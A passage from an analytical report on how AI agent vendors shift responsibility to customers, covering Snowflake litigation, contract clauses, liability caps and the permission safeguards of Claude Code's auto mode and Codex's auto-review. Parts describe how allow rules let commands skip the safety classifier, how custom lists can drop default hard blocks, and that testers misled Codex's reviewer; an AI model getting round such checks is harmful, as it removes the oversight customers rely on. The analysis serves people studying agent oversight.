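Snowflake still faces lawsuits, though, and the judicial panel that grouped them noted a common allegation that Snowflake works on a "shared responsibility" model and is jointly responsible with its clients, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. The plaintiffs used the cloud industry's own formula to argue that a vendor should be liable. In October 2025 the judge allowed negligence claims by parents and students in Los Angeles to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether Snowflake was at fault.

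For agent platforms, the Snowflake precedent is more relevant to settings than to prompts. Once multi-factor login is on, it obstructs a password thief even if the customer's staff are not paying attention, whereas a confirmation prompt helps only if somebody notices the bad action. A default cap on refunds or bulk changes would therefore be closer to Snowflake's remedy than turning on prompts for every customer, which could add to the burden that critics complain of.

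### What defenders reply

A safeguard that people sometimes ignore may still reduce harm. Suppose (with invented figures) that the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong and worth £30 each. If the employee answering the approval prompts catches only five of the 20, the retailer avoids losing £150. Checking all 1,000 at ten seconds each takes under three hours and costs about £42 in wages, which leaves a net saving of about £108. But the employee has also approved the other 15 wrong refunds. The prompt has reduced the harm and increased the retailer's share of the blame for the remaining errors, so its defenders and critics can both be right.

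The saving holds only if nothing else changes. Green warns that human oversight gives people a false sense of security. A retailer that trusted the prompt might let the agent handle £300 refunds, and one more missed error of that size would wipe out the £150 saving.

A vendor's safeguards should be compared with the better ones it could have offered. Defenders can rightly say that offering none would be worse, which is a good reason not to penalise vendors merely for supplying safeguards. Snowflake's customers were better off with optional multi-factor login than with none, but the dispute was over whether Snowflake should have made it the default or at least let administrators enforce it. Similarly, the vendor could have designed the retailer's prompt to show the shopper's complaint beside the order.

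Business customers have more freedom than consumers to refuse a product or negotiate its terms, and CISA itself urges them to ask vendors hard questions and make security part of their purchasing. But large buyers evidently do not always use their bargaining power to get safer defaults. Snowflake's customers included AT&T and Ticketmaster, yet the weak default survived until after the thefts, and Ramaswamy then reported no noticeable effect on Snowflake's ability to sign up new customers. A small retailer has less bargaining power than these companies, and the shopper has none.

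### Evidence that would show a transfer

A safeguard transfers responsibility to the customer when it increases the customer's share of blame or loss more than the customer's practical ability to prevent the harm. The fact that a customer has responsibilities does not by itself show a transfer. Testing for one means comparing the customer's position with the safeguard to its position without the safeguard, or under a safer design that the vendor could reasonably have supplied.

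| Question | Evidence of a transfer | Evidence of a fair division |
|---|---|---|
| Could the customer use the safeguard? | Under normal working conditions people miss most bad actions, or the customer lacks the setting it needs | People catch most bad actions with the information on the screen |
| Who made the decisive choice? | The vendor knew of the weakness and passed over a cheap, safer default | The customer switched off a safe default after a clear warning |
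| What can the record prove? | The log shows the approval but not what the person saw | The customer can use the log to trace an error to the model or platform |
| Who took the blame? | The vendor cites the unused safeguard and nobody examines the design | Investigators examine both, and the vendor corrects its part |
| Who bore the loss? | The customer pays for harm that the vendor could have prevented more cheaply | Each party pays for failures in the part it controlled |

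No single row is enough to show that responsibility has moved to the customer. A contract may put every loss on the customer while the safeguards work well, in which case the customer has unfavorable terms but can protect itself. Or the prompts may be useless while the vendor pays for the damage, in which case the design is bad but the loss hasn't moved to the customer.

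## What standard contracts assign to the customer

Before any agent starts work, the contract between vendor and customer largely determines who will bear a loss. Few businesses discuss its clauses beforehand. Under the AWS Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026), a customer is bound when it clicks a button or starts using the services, whichever comes first.

Standard contracts make the customer responsible for what its agents do and limit what the vendor owes when its product fails. Most also include an indemnity, a promise to pay for another party's legal claims, but it covers only one kind of claim. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, but a retailer would still start from the contract's text to work out what it could recover.

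### Responsibility for the agent's actions

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, have a section on "dots and agentic features", which act and share content on the customer's behalf. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give these features, and is responsible for what they do. The customer must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and messages. The section applies to both consumers and businesses.

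The duty of oversight makes supervision a contractual obligation. Its wording is flexible, which is reasonable because a £30 refund needs less review than a change to every address in the database. But the retailer cannot know in advance how much review will be enough. If the service employee approves 199 correct refunds and then a mistaken one for £3,000, OpenAI can argue that the last one needed closer review. The retailer would then have to show that its review was adequate, and the mistaken refund would be the main evidence against it.

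Google Cloud's terms for business customers are more detailed. They make the customer "solely responsible" for authorising an agent's access to data and systems, deciding whether the agent suits the job, supervising it in live use, and the actions it performs. The customer can control access, judge whether the agent is suitable and arrange for someone to supervise it, but the agent's actions also depend on the model.

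Google's definition of an agent includes systems that work "in a supervised or autonomous manner", so the customer's responsibility stays the same however independently the agent acts. CoSAI's framework, by contrast, moves accountability towards the application developer and the vendor as the agent becomes more autonomous.

Buyers of the Business Edition of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* accept a shorter contract, last modified on 30 March 2026. It makes them solely responsible for configuring and supervising agents, for authorising the agents' access, and for "all actions they perform". A team's administrator is also responsible for everything its members do. If the retailer bought this edition, it could not defend itself against Google by blaming the employee who approved a bad refund.

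The AWS Responsible AI Policy (2025), one of several Amazon documents on the subject, makes customers and their end users responsible for decisions, advice, actions and "failures to take action". The retailer would therefore also be responsible for a refund that its agent should have issued but did not. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must assess the risks and provide suitable human oversight and testing.

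Amazon has separate terms for AgentCore Payments, which connects customers' agents with digital wallets and sellers. AWS (2026) requires customers to test and monitor their use of the service and to add suitable safeguards, "such as human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who checks or approves payments. Customers are solely responsible for transactions and disputes. Amazon may limit the size, frequency or volume of payments at any time, which could stop a runaway agent, but it has no duty to do so.

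Amazon added the clause in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. In September, Amazon removed the word "Preview" from the feature's name. ConductAtlas found no other substantive change in that update, so the customer remained solely responsible after the trial period ended.

OpenAI also makes customers responsible for purchases and tells them to promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. With either vendor, the retailer's best chance of recovering a mistaken payment may be through a contract with another company.

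The customer's responsibility also extends to outside tools. ChatGPT can act on other companies' services through apps, for example by requesting a restaurant reservation. OpenAI makes the customer solely responsible for these actions and warns it to enable only apps it trusts and whose terms it has reviewed. Google disclaims liability for third-party services that customers reach through its agents. The customer can switch an app off, but these contracts give it no claim against OpenAI or Google for the other company's part in an error.

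Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which differ from its business terms, define "Actions" as steps the service takes on a user's behalf, such as operating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. The user also accepts that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and should not rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy.

An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms requires business customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using or sharing it. Anthropic uses the same wording in its contract for schools.

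The business clause suits a chatbot that drafts letters, because someone can read the draft before sending it. When an agent issues refunds, nobody can check a refund beforehand unless the platform pauses the agent. The consumer clause fits agents better because it mentions actions, but its advice is hard to follow. Users can check a proposed action if a prompt describes it fully, but once an action is complete, they can only find out whether it was correct.

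The subscription determines which of the two contracts applies. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code when someone uses it through an individual plan, and its commercial terms when a company uses it through a business plan. Two programmers at the retailer could therefore run the same agent on the same files under different contracts if one of them used a personal subscription.

| Contract | Covers | Date | What the customer answers for |
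|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, service terms | Consumers and businesses | 13 November 2026 | Agents' actions, suitable oversight, and purchases |
| Google Cloud, service-specific terms | Businesses | 18 February 2026 or later | Agents' actions, access, suitability and supervision |
| Google Cloud, Gemini Enterprise Business Edition | Businesses | 30 March 2026 | Configuration, access, supervision and all actions |
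| AWS, Responsible AI Policy | All users of its AI services | 13 January 2025 | Decisions, advice, actions and failures to act |
| AWS, AgentCore Payments | AWS customers | 11 May 2026 | Safeguards, transactions and disputes |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | Individuals | 8 October 2025 | All inputs and all actions |
| Anthropic, older commercial terms | Businesses | Undated | Judging outputs, with human review where appropriate |

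Cloud contracts have long made customers responsible for activity in their accounts, so vendors can reasonably say that little of this is new. But the account clause in the AWS Customer Agreement has an exception for activity caused by Amazon's breach of contract. The agent clauses from OpenAI and Google contain no matching exception, and neither does Amazon's clause on agent payments. A customer would have to look for one elsewhere in its contract.

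### How a $900,000 loss passes through the contract

The figures in this example are invented, but the clauses that apply to them are real. The retailer pays its vendor $60,000 a year. An employee asks the agent to clear out old test orders, and the agent deletes the live order database. This costs the retailer $900,000: $500,000 in lost profit while it cannot ship, $250,000 to rebuild its records, and $150,000 for overtime and duplicate deliveries.

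The retailer must first identify a promise that AWS broke. A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product, and a disclaimer withdraws promises that the law might otherwise read into the sale. AWS supplies its services "as is" and declines to promise that customers' content will not be "lost or altered". It does promise to maintain reasonable security measures, but an agent that deletes data using permissions the retailer gave it has not obviously breached those measures.

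OpenAI's *Business Terms* give customers more grounds for a claim, because OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The contract is undated, and the company's newer service terms no longer mention it by name. If the documentation describes a confirmation prompt before every deletion and no prompt appears, the retailer has a claim. But the service may well have matched its documentation even if the prompt contains nothing useful to the employee. Elish found in the certification of autopilots the same gap between meeting a specification and helping the operator.

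Even if the retailer does find a breach, the contract excludes some kinds of loss. Amazon excludes lost profits, revenue and customers, along with "the value of your content". Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, among other losses. OpenAI's *Business Terms* exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, but make exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and breaches of OpenAI's security obligations.

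These exclusions would probably prevent the retailer from recovering its $500,000 of lost profit. Under Amazon's or Anthropic's wording, the vendor could also contest the $250,000 for rebuilding records by arguing that it measures the value of lost data. If that argument succeeded, the retailer might be able to claim only the $150,000 for overtime and deliveries.

Finally, a liability cap limits the total the vendor must pay. If the cap is one year's fees, the vendor pays at most $60,000 and the retailer bears at least $840,000 of the loss. Amazon's cap can be lower because it counts only the fees for the services that gave rise to the claim. If the retailer spent $15,000 of the $60,000 on the agent platform and the rest on storage, it could bear $885,000 of the loss.

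Vendors set separate liability limits for previews and betas, which are products released before they are ready for general sale. Google Cloud limits its liability for them to $25,000 or the contract's ordinary cap, whichever is lower. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. AWS limits its liability to what the customer paid for the preview, so it owes nothing if the preview was free.

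| Terms that apply | Date | Most the vendor pays | Least the retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, ordinary services | 1 June 2026 | $60,000, if all the fees were for the services concerned | $840,000 |
| Anthropic, commercial terms quoted by ConductAtlas | 17 June 2025 | $60,000 | $840,000 |
| OpenAI, business terms | Undated | $60,000, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | $840,000 |
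| Google Cloud, preview products | 18 February 2026 or later | $25,000 | $875,000 |
| Anthropic, beta services | Undated | $1,000 | $899,000 |
| AWS, free preview | 11 May 2026 | Nothing | $900,000 |

The date for Anthropic's commercial terms comes from ConductAtlas. The last column gives minimums because a retailer recovers nothing if it cannot prove a breach or if all its losses fall into excluded categories.

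Vendors are open about the status of previews. Google advises against using them for personal data, and Amazon advises against using them for sensitive data. A retailer that connected a preview agent to an order database containing shoppers' names and addresses would be ignoring Google's advice. The low limits matter more when an established product adds a preview feature. Google says that its unrelated commitments for the main product still apply when one component is a preview, but if the retailer's data were deleted, it would still need to know which component had deleted it.

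Individuals get less protection. Anthropic's consumer terms disclaim liability for even direct losses as far as the law allows, and cap its total liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A sole trader running a small shop through a $20-a-month individual plan could recover at most $120.

### Whether the limits are fair

The vendors' best argument about the deleted database is that the retailer should have backed it up. AWS makes customers responsible for backing up their content, which the retailer can do cheaply. If a nightly backup costs $5,000 a year and would have reduced the loss from $900,000 to $40,000, the retailer was best placed to prevent most of the harm, regardless of any fault in the model. But a backup cannot recover money that an agent has paid to a stranger or 2,000 parcels delivered to the wrong addresses.

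Caps also protect vendors from a risk that few customers face, because one faulty model update can reach every customer on the same day. If a vendor has 10,000 customers that each pay $60,000 a year, and an update costs one in 20 of them $900,000 each, the losses come to $450 million, or three quarters of the vendor's annual revenue. A cap of one year's fees would limit the vendor's liability to $30 million. Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer its services without such limits, and a vendor with unlimited liability would charge more.

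A liability cap can still leave the vendor with a reason to take care. In the earlier example of the $2 million check on destructive commands, a vendor that paid each of the 50 yearly losses up to a $60,000 cap would owe $3 million a year. The check would save the vendor four fifths of that, or $2.4 million a year, and recover its cost in ten months.

Disclaimers and exclusions of certain losses weaken this incentive more than the cap does. If the vendor promised nothing about the agent's behaviour, or if the customers' losses are mainly lost profits and data, it may owe nothing, even under a contract with a $60,000 cap. Its remaining reasons to build the check are to protect its reputation and keep its customers. These reasons may be strong, but only if customers learn about the failures and can compare vendors.

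### When the customer must pay the vendor

Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. The AWS Customer Agreement requires a business to defend Amazon against third-party claims concerning the business's use of the services and to cover the resulting losses. If a shopper whose purchases reached a stranger sued Amazon, Amazon could pass the cost to the retailer. The liability cap would not limit the amount the retailer owed, because it does not apply to indemnity payments.

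OpenAI's *Business Terms* have a similar clause for claims related to applications that customers build on its services, and also exempt it from the cap. The retailer's refund agent would be such an application if the retailer built it on OpenAI's programming interface. Although both contracts apply the cap to each party, the exemption means that the retailer could owe the vendor an unlimited amount for shoppers' claims, while the vendor would owe the retailer at most $60,000 for a deleted database.

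The shopper can still choose whom to sue, but the indemnity can make the retailer pay even if the shopper sues the vendor. Of all the clauses here, it comes closest to making the customer bear liability for harm to other people. The safeguards have little effect on this, since Amazon's version applies whether or not the retailer used them.

### Indemnities that depend on safeguards

Vendors give more generous indemnities of their own. OpenAI, Google and Amazon promise to defend business customers against claims that AI output infringes intellectual property, such as copyright, and to pay the resulting costs. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reported that Anthropic introduced similar protection in late 2023, after Microsoft, Adobe, IBM and others.

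None of these indemnities covers damage done by an agent's actions, such as a deleted database, a mistaken refund or a parcel sent to the wrong person. Google Cloud's output indemnity covers only "Generated Output", and the company states explicitly that the actions an agent performs "are not Generated Output".

AWS accepts far more liability for copyright claims than for an agent's bad actions. If a photographer sued the retailer for $900,000 over product pictures that an Amazon image model had generated, and the retailer had met all the conditions, AWS would defend the case and pay the whole judgment, because this promise has no cap. If an agent destroyed data and the retailer lost the same $900,000, AWS would pay at most $60,000. Vendors can evidently accept uncapped liability for a risk that worries customers. Copyright claims may also be easier to accept, because the vendor chose the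 training data and can defend many similar lawsuits with the same arguments, whereas the harm from a bad action varies with each customer's systems.

In August 2026, Amazon extended its indemnity to two agents, AWS DevOps Agent and AWS Security Agent, and to its Quick service (ConductAtlas, 2026). The scope of the indemnity did not change. Amazon would defend a customer if DevOps Agent wrote a script that copied somebody's protected code, but the indemnity would not apply if the same script took the customer's website offline.

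Customers can also lose the vendor's indemnity if they disable or ignore the vendor's safeguards. OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Google does so if the customer disregards, disables, modifies or circumvents its filters, instructions or other tools. Amazon does so if the customer interferes with the available filters and tools, fails to enable them, or disregards instructions.

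Microsoft took the same approach. The copyright commitment it announced for its Copilot products in September 2023 applied only to customers that used the built-in guardrails and content filters. When Microsoft extended the commitment to its Azure OpenAI service later that year, it also required customers to adopt mitigations, such as instructing the model not to infringe copyright, testing their applications and keeping the test results.

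Such conditions are reasonable in principle. An insurer may require a shop to lock its doors, and a vendor that builds a filter against copied text should not have to pay when a customer turns it off. The conditions also give customers a financial reason to use protections that benefit outsiders such as the photographer.

Amazon's phrase "fail to enable" can apply to a filter that Amazon ships switched off. The customer then bears the consequences of Amazon's default, contrary to CISA's advice. A small retailer may first learn of the filter when Amazon rejects its claim.

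Another problem is that OpenAI's word "ignored" might cover an employee who dismissed a warning without reading it. The clause is limited to "relevant" features, so a missed refund prompt should not affect a copyright claim. But if a tool warned that a product description closely matched a published text, and a tired employee clicked past the warning, OpenAI could argue that the indemnity no longer applied. The retailer would then have been better protected without the warning, unless the retailer should have known about the copying anyway.

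To claim Amazon's indemnity, a customer must also keep and provide enough records to judge whether it qualifies. The retailer therefore has to enable the filter and be able to prove, perhaps years later, that the filter was on when the model produced the disputed picture. Its logs could help prove this if they record settings as well as actions.

*Generative AI indemnification exclusions*, a page from the tracking service ConductAtlas, shows that Amazon's exclusions were still in the terms captured on 2 October 2026. It also reports clauses of this type at 224 of the 343 platforms the service follows. But the category is loose, and its examples from other companies include a rule about giving prompt notice of a claim, so the count does not show how many vendors make protection depend on safeguards.

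### What a customer can bargain back

A large enough customer can ask for changes to these standard terms. OpenAI's and Amazon's terms both allow for a separate agreement with the customer. A retailer that spends $60,000 a year has little leverage, but it can still work out which changes are worth asking for.

Raising the cap may help the retailer less than expected if the exclusions stay the same. With the cap tripled to $180,000, it would recover at most $150,000, because only its overtime and delivery costs might count. If the vendor instead agreed to count the cost of rebuilding data, $400,000 of the loss would qualify, but the original cap would still limit the payment to $60,000. With both changes, the retailer could recover $180,000. It would still bear $720,000, so a good backup may be worth more to it than better contract terms.

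Exceptions to the cap could matter more in a serious case. OpenAI's *Business Terms* already lift the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If a vendor knew that its agent sometimes deleted live databases and shipped it anyway, a customer with such a clause might be able to recover more than the $60,000 limit. A customer could ask for a similar exception where an agent exceeds its configured permissions or a documented guardrail fails to run. Vendors would probably accept these exceptions more readily than general liability for bad decisions, because they concern parts of the system that the vendor controls. CoSAI similarly advises seeking clauses on shared accountability for the most autonomous agents.

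Any such clause must also state that it overrides the vendor's other documents. OpenAI's service terms prevail if they conflict with the customer's main agreement, and AWS's prevail over its Customer Agreement. If a retailer negotiated a promise about agents' actions in the main contract, a standard clause making the customer responsible for those actions could therefore override it. The retailer would also need protection against later changes, since AWS can amend its standard agreement by posting a new version online.

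Answers to a security questionnaire are a weak substitute for contract terms. The Cloud Security Alliance's 320 questions may help the retailer choose a supplier, but Amazon's agreement excludes additional terms related to responses to questionnaires or requests for proposals. If a salesperson writes that the platform blocks bulk deletions, the retailer should have that statement put into the contract.

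Another option is to buy the work instead of the tool. Hiring the vendor's consultants is not equivalent to this. When AWS's professional services staff help a customer build an AI system, AWS promises skilled and professional work. If the work falls short and the customer complains within 90 days, AWS will redo it or refund the fee. The customer remains solely responsible for testing and deploying the system and for everything that happens once it is live, and must keep AWS's staff out of the live environment.

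A contract that guaranteed results would divide the risk differently. The vendor might run the refund agent itself and promise no more than five wrong refunds in every 1,000. If 20 in 1,000 were wrong, at £30 each, it would owe the retailer £450 for the 15 above the limit. The vendor would have a financial reason to improve its model and its checks. It would also want control over the refund rules and the quality of the order data, to avoid paying for the retailer's mistakes.

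## How default safeguards and confirmation prompts work

The deletion that cost the retailer $900,000 began with one command, which several safeguards could have stopped before it ran. The vendor controlled some of these safeguards, and the retailer's administrator or the employee at the keyboard controlled others.

Suppose the employee is a programmer who types "clear out the old test orders" into Claude Code, and the agent proposes the deletion because it has misread how the database is organised.

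### One command, layer by layer

Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default. Anthropic's documentation lists this mode's checks in a fixed order, and the first check that applies decides what happens. Rules that people wrote in advance come first. A refusal rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule forces a confirmation prompt, and an allow rule lets the command run. If no rule matches, the agent can generally read files and edit those in its project folder without asking. Almost everything else goes to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In Manual mode, the older default, the programmer reviews these actions instead, along with most file edits.

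The deletion would therefore go to the classifier. Its default rules stop the agent from deleting a lasting resource that it did not create and the user did not name. The programmer mentioned only test orders, so the classifier should block the deletion. The agent would then receive the reason and look for another way to do the job.

This safeguard could fail if, a week earlier, the programmer had tired of approving the retailer's own clean-up script and allowed every command that begins with the script's name. If the deletion uses that script, the rule approves it before the classifier can examine it. Anthropic warns that even a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive option that the rule's author did not foresee. A setting that sends nearly all shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to the classifier would close this gap, but someone has to turn it on.

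A sandbox instead limits what a command can reach once it runs. With network access blocked, the command could not have contacted the order database.

| Layer | Who sets it | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule | Administrator or user | Blocks it, even in the mode that skips other checks |
| Ask rule | Administrator or user | Stops for a person's answer, even in auto mode |
| Allow rule | Administrator or user | Lets it run without review |
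| Automated review | The vendor writes the basic rules; administrators and users add to them | Should block it unless the user named the database |
| Confirmation prompt | The vendor designs it; the user answers | Shows the command and waits |
| Sandbox | Administrator or user | Keeps the command away from the database if the network is closed |

Whether developers can override an administrator's rule depends on where the administrator sets it. They cannot override a refusal rule that the administrator sets for the whole organisation. But if the administrator adds "do not change the live database" to the classifier's ordinary rules, a developer can add a personal exception that takes precedence. Anthropic states that such a rule is not "a hard policy boundary". A retailer could easily believe it had prohibited something that its developers could still allow.

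### What the person sees and what the answer permits

Platforms ask for permission in several ways, and the same click can authorise one command or a month of them.

| Design | What the person sees | What the choice authorises | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Usually the command, sometimes only a short question | That action | Once |
| Approval of a plan | A written description of the intended work | The start of the work, with fewer or no later prompts | Usually the rest of the task or session |
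| "Always allow" | An ordinary prompt with an extra option | All later actions of the same kind | The session, or until someone removes the permission |
| Standing rule | Nothing when the action happens | Every action that matches the rule | Until someone changes the rule |
| Automated review | Nothing, unless the reviewer blocks the action | Whatever the reviewing model accepts | While the mode is on |

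Prompts to approve a single action are the most common type and tend to include the least explanation. Wang and colleagues found that Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked for approval with almost no context, while Claude Code showed the raw command. Prompts for file changes and plans showed more, such as a comparison of old and new text. The retailer's programmer would have seen a line of code in which one word distinguished the test orders from the live ones, and a service employee would probably not have known which word to check.

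A plan is easier to read, but it describes actions the agent has not yet worked out in detail. "Remove old test orders" would look right in a plan, but the mistaken command would come later. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, adds another checkpoint when the code is finished. In Claude Code, approving a plan also changes how the agent is supervised afterward. One option starts auto mode, and another has the user review each edit. If the user opened the session with permission to bypass checks, approving the plan can turn off nearly all further prompts.

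"Always allow" similarly answers the current request and many later ones. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command can also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and hands later reviews to the classifier. Wang and colleagues call the gradual widening of permissions "scope creep", and found no product that showed users how far permissions had widened during a session. Permissions can also be difficult to withdraw. When Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke it inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it when reopened.

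Standing rules avoid repeated questions, but how reliably they are enforced depends on who can write them. People without technical training usually write instructions in plain language, which many products pass to the agent's model without any other enforcement. Rules enforced by ordinary software are more reliable, but they require someone who can write a configuration file. Wang and colleagues conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default. The retailer's service department would be in that position unless an administrator wrote its rules.

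### Better designs on paper

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for user-controlled permissions and identified three recurring aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. Twelve proposals reduced the user's effort, eleven defined their rules formally, and twelve enforced them predictably, but none fully achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did.

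The five commercial agents tested in May and June 2026 tended either to ask for approval often or to rely on automated review that users could barely inspect or control. The unannounced approvals came from the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, under which it created an email draft, for example, without asking. The only other options were to always allow the tool or to block it. Vendors have since changed their products, but the example shows that a setting's name can mislead users about who reviews an action.

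Wang and colleagues reported that none of the 21 systems they examined checked actions against the user's request in the way several research papers proposed. That is hard to reconcile even with the products available at the time of their survey, in April 2026, because Anthropic had released auto mode in March and OpenAI released a similar feature in April. But their objections to such checks are still relevant. A request often omits something that only the user knows, such as which orders are tests, and a better model still wouldn't have that information. Attackers may also be able to manipulate both the agent and the model reviewing it.

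### How auto mode decides

The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. The second pass prevents many needless blocks but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

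Anthropic designed the classifier to receive the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic excluded the agent's explanations so that the agent could not argue for a bad action, and excluded tool results to guard against prompt injection. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them. Anthropic's servers now carry out the review in many sessions, but the documentation describes the same restrictions on the classifier's input when Claude Code itself sends the request.

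This protection limits what the classifier can check. The classifier never receives the description of the retailer's database that the agent misread. It can detect that the programmer did not name the database, but it cannot check whether a table called "orders_old" really contains test orders.

A written exception can override an ordinary block, and so can an explicit instruction from the user if it describes the exact action. For example, "delete the orders database" could permit the deletion, but "clear out the old test orders" would not. Neither a written exception nor an explicit instruction can override a hard block. The built-in hard block covers sending code, secrets or other sensitive data to an outside destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier is designed never to approve this, so a user who wants to do it must leave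 auto mode or run the command personally.

Even that built-in limit disappears if a customer writes its own list of hard blocks and leaves out the entry that keeps the defaults. Anthropic advises omitting that entry only when the customer intends to "take full ownership of the list".

By default, Claude Code handles a few deletions, such as a command to erase the user's entire home directory, without relying on the classifier. In a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), it asks the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic cautions that this check can miss some commands.

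If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Customers cannot change these thresholds. Anthropic originally ended an unattended run at the threshold if no one was available to approve the action, but according to the current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action.

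Users can also set limits in conversation. If the programmer writes "don't touch the live database", the classifier treats that as a reason to block actions that would. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic recommends a refusal rule for any limit that must be guaranteed, which again favours customers who know how to write one.

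Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but it also removes some of the check-ins with the user that Anthropic elsewhere presents as contributing to safety. In the retailer's case, asking "Do you mean the test database?" would have been the simplest way to save the orders.

### Codex and office assistants

OpenAI's Codex relies more heavily on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs without network access by default, and that the operating system typically confines it to the current project. Codex works without asking inside those limits and requests approval to go beyond them. The user reviews these requests by default but can assign them to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same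 either way.

The retailer's deletion would have needed the network, so under its default settings Codex would have had to request permission, however harmless the command looked. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate how many actions never reach the reviewer with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and only 720 went to review. Because the reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, Codex could overwrite the only copy of some order records without asking anyone if the programmer kept it in the project folder.

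| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to review | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
| Tool results | Withheld from the classifier | Available to the reviewer |
| Repeated refusals | Return to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | End the agent's current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
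| Company and user in conflict | A user's exception can override the company's ordinary block | The company's policy takes precedence |

Codex's reviewer can read tool results, so it might have detected the agent's misunderstanding of the database, but instructions planted in those results could also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn customers not to treat it as a guarantee of security. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it.

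Internally, OpenAI goes further than the default by requiring Codex to stay within the sandbox. It also lets Codex connect to expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A customer could copy this arrangement but would need to know which destinations its programmers use.

Approval prompts varied even within a single office assistant. When Michael and Roesner connected ChatGPT to outside services, its ordinary chat asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser, offered no permission settings for it, and opened Gmail there without the approval that ordinary chat required. An employee used to the prompts in ordinary chat could therefore wrongly expect agent mode to ask for approval too.

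Among the business platforms, Wang and colleagues note that Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can refer a decision to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. The person sees an explanation of the risk and can add comments or changes. This is more informative than a raw command, but an agent that is confidently wrong would not trigger the referral. Salesforce's agent platform labels data internally to help protect it, but users cannot see the labels, so they cannot check the vendor's work.

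### How the default changed

The default determines who reviews the agent's actions when nobody chooses a mode. The retailer's programmers became reviewers by using the product in Manual mode, while in auto mode Anthropic's model does most of the reviewing.

Turning off a safe default also leaves evidence that the vendor can cite later. The first time someone starts an interactive session with Claude Code's least protected mode enabled, which skips nearly all checks, a dialog asks the user to "accept responsibility" for actions taken without those checks. Claude Code saves the answer and normally does not ask again. Auto mode does not require this acceptance, but the first time it starts by default, the user gets a notice with a link to the documentation.

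Anthropic introduced auto mode as an opt-in research preview in the week of 23 March 2026. The existing default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described as "purposefully conservative", required approval for every file write and shell command. The preview began on the Team plan, and administrators could disable it. In early June, Anthropic extended it to customers who reach its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services (*Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*, 2026).

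On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic justified the change by citing its own tests, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Enterprise customers, and those using the API or a cloud service, still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

That exception lasted about six weeks. Anthropic's release notes (2026) show that the default reached the cloud services on 25 September and every plan and provider on 28 September. A day later, Anthropic extended it to some unattended runs, but reversed this on 16 October. In late October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

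As of November 2026, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, both in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. It starts in Manual mode for unattended runs and for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In unattended runs, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged for it. Administrators can disable auto mode, and a user's own saved default generally still applies.

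This is more control than Snowflake gave its customers, whose administrators could not make multi-factor login compulsory. But administrators can use that control only if they notice the change. If the retailer began using Claude Code in July, kept the default settings and installed each update, its programmers approved commands themselves that summer, but by October Anthropic's classifier was approving most of them.

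### When the vendor's model gives the approval

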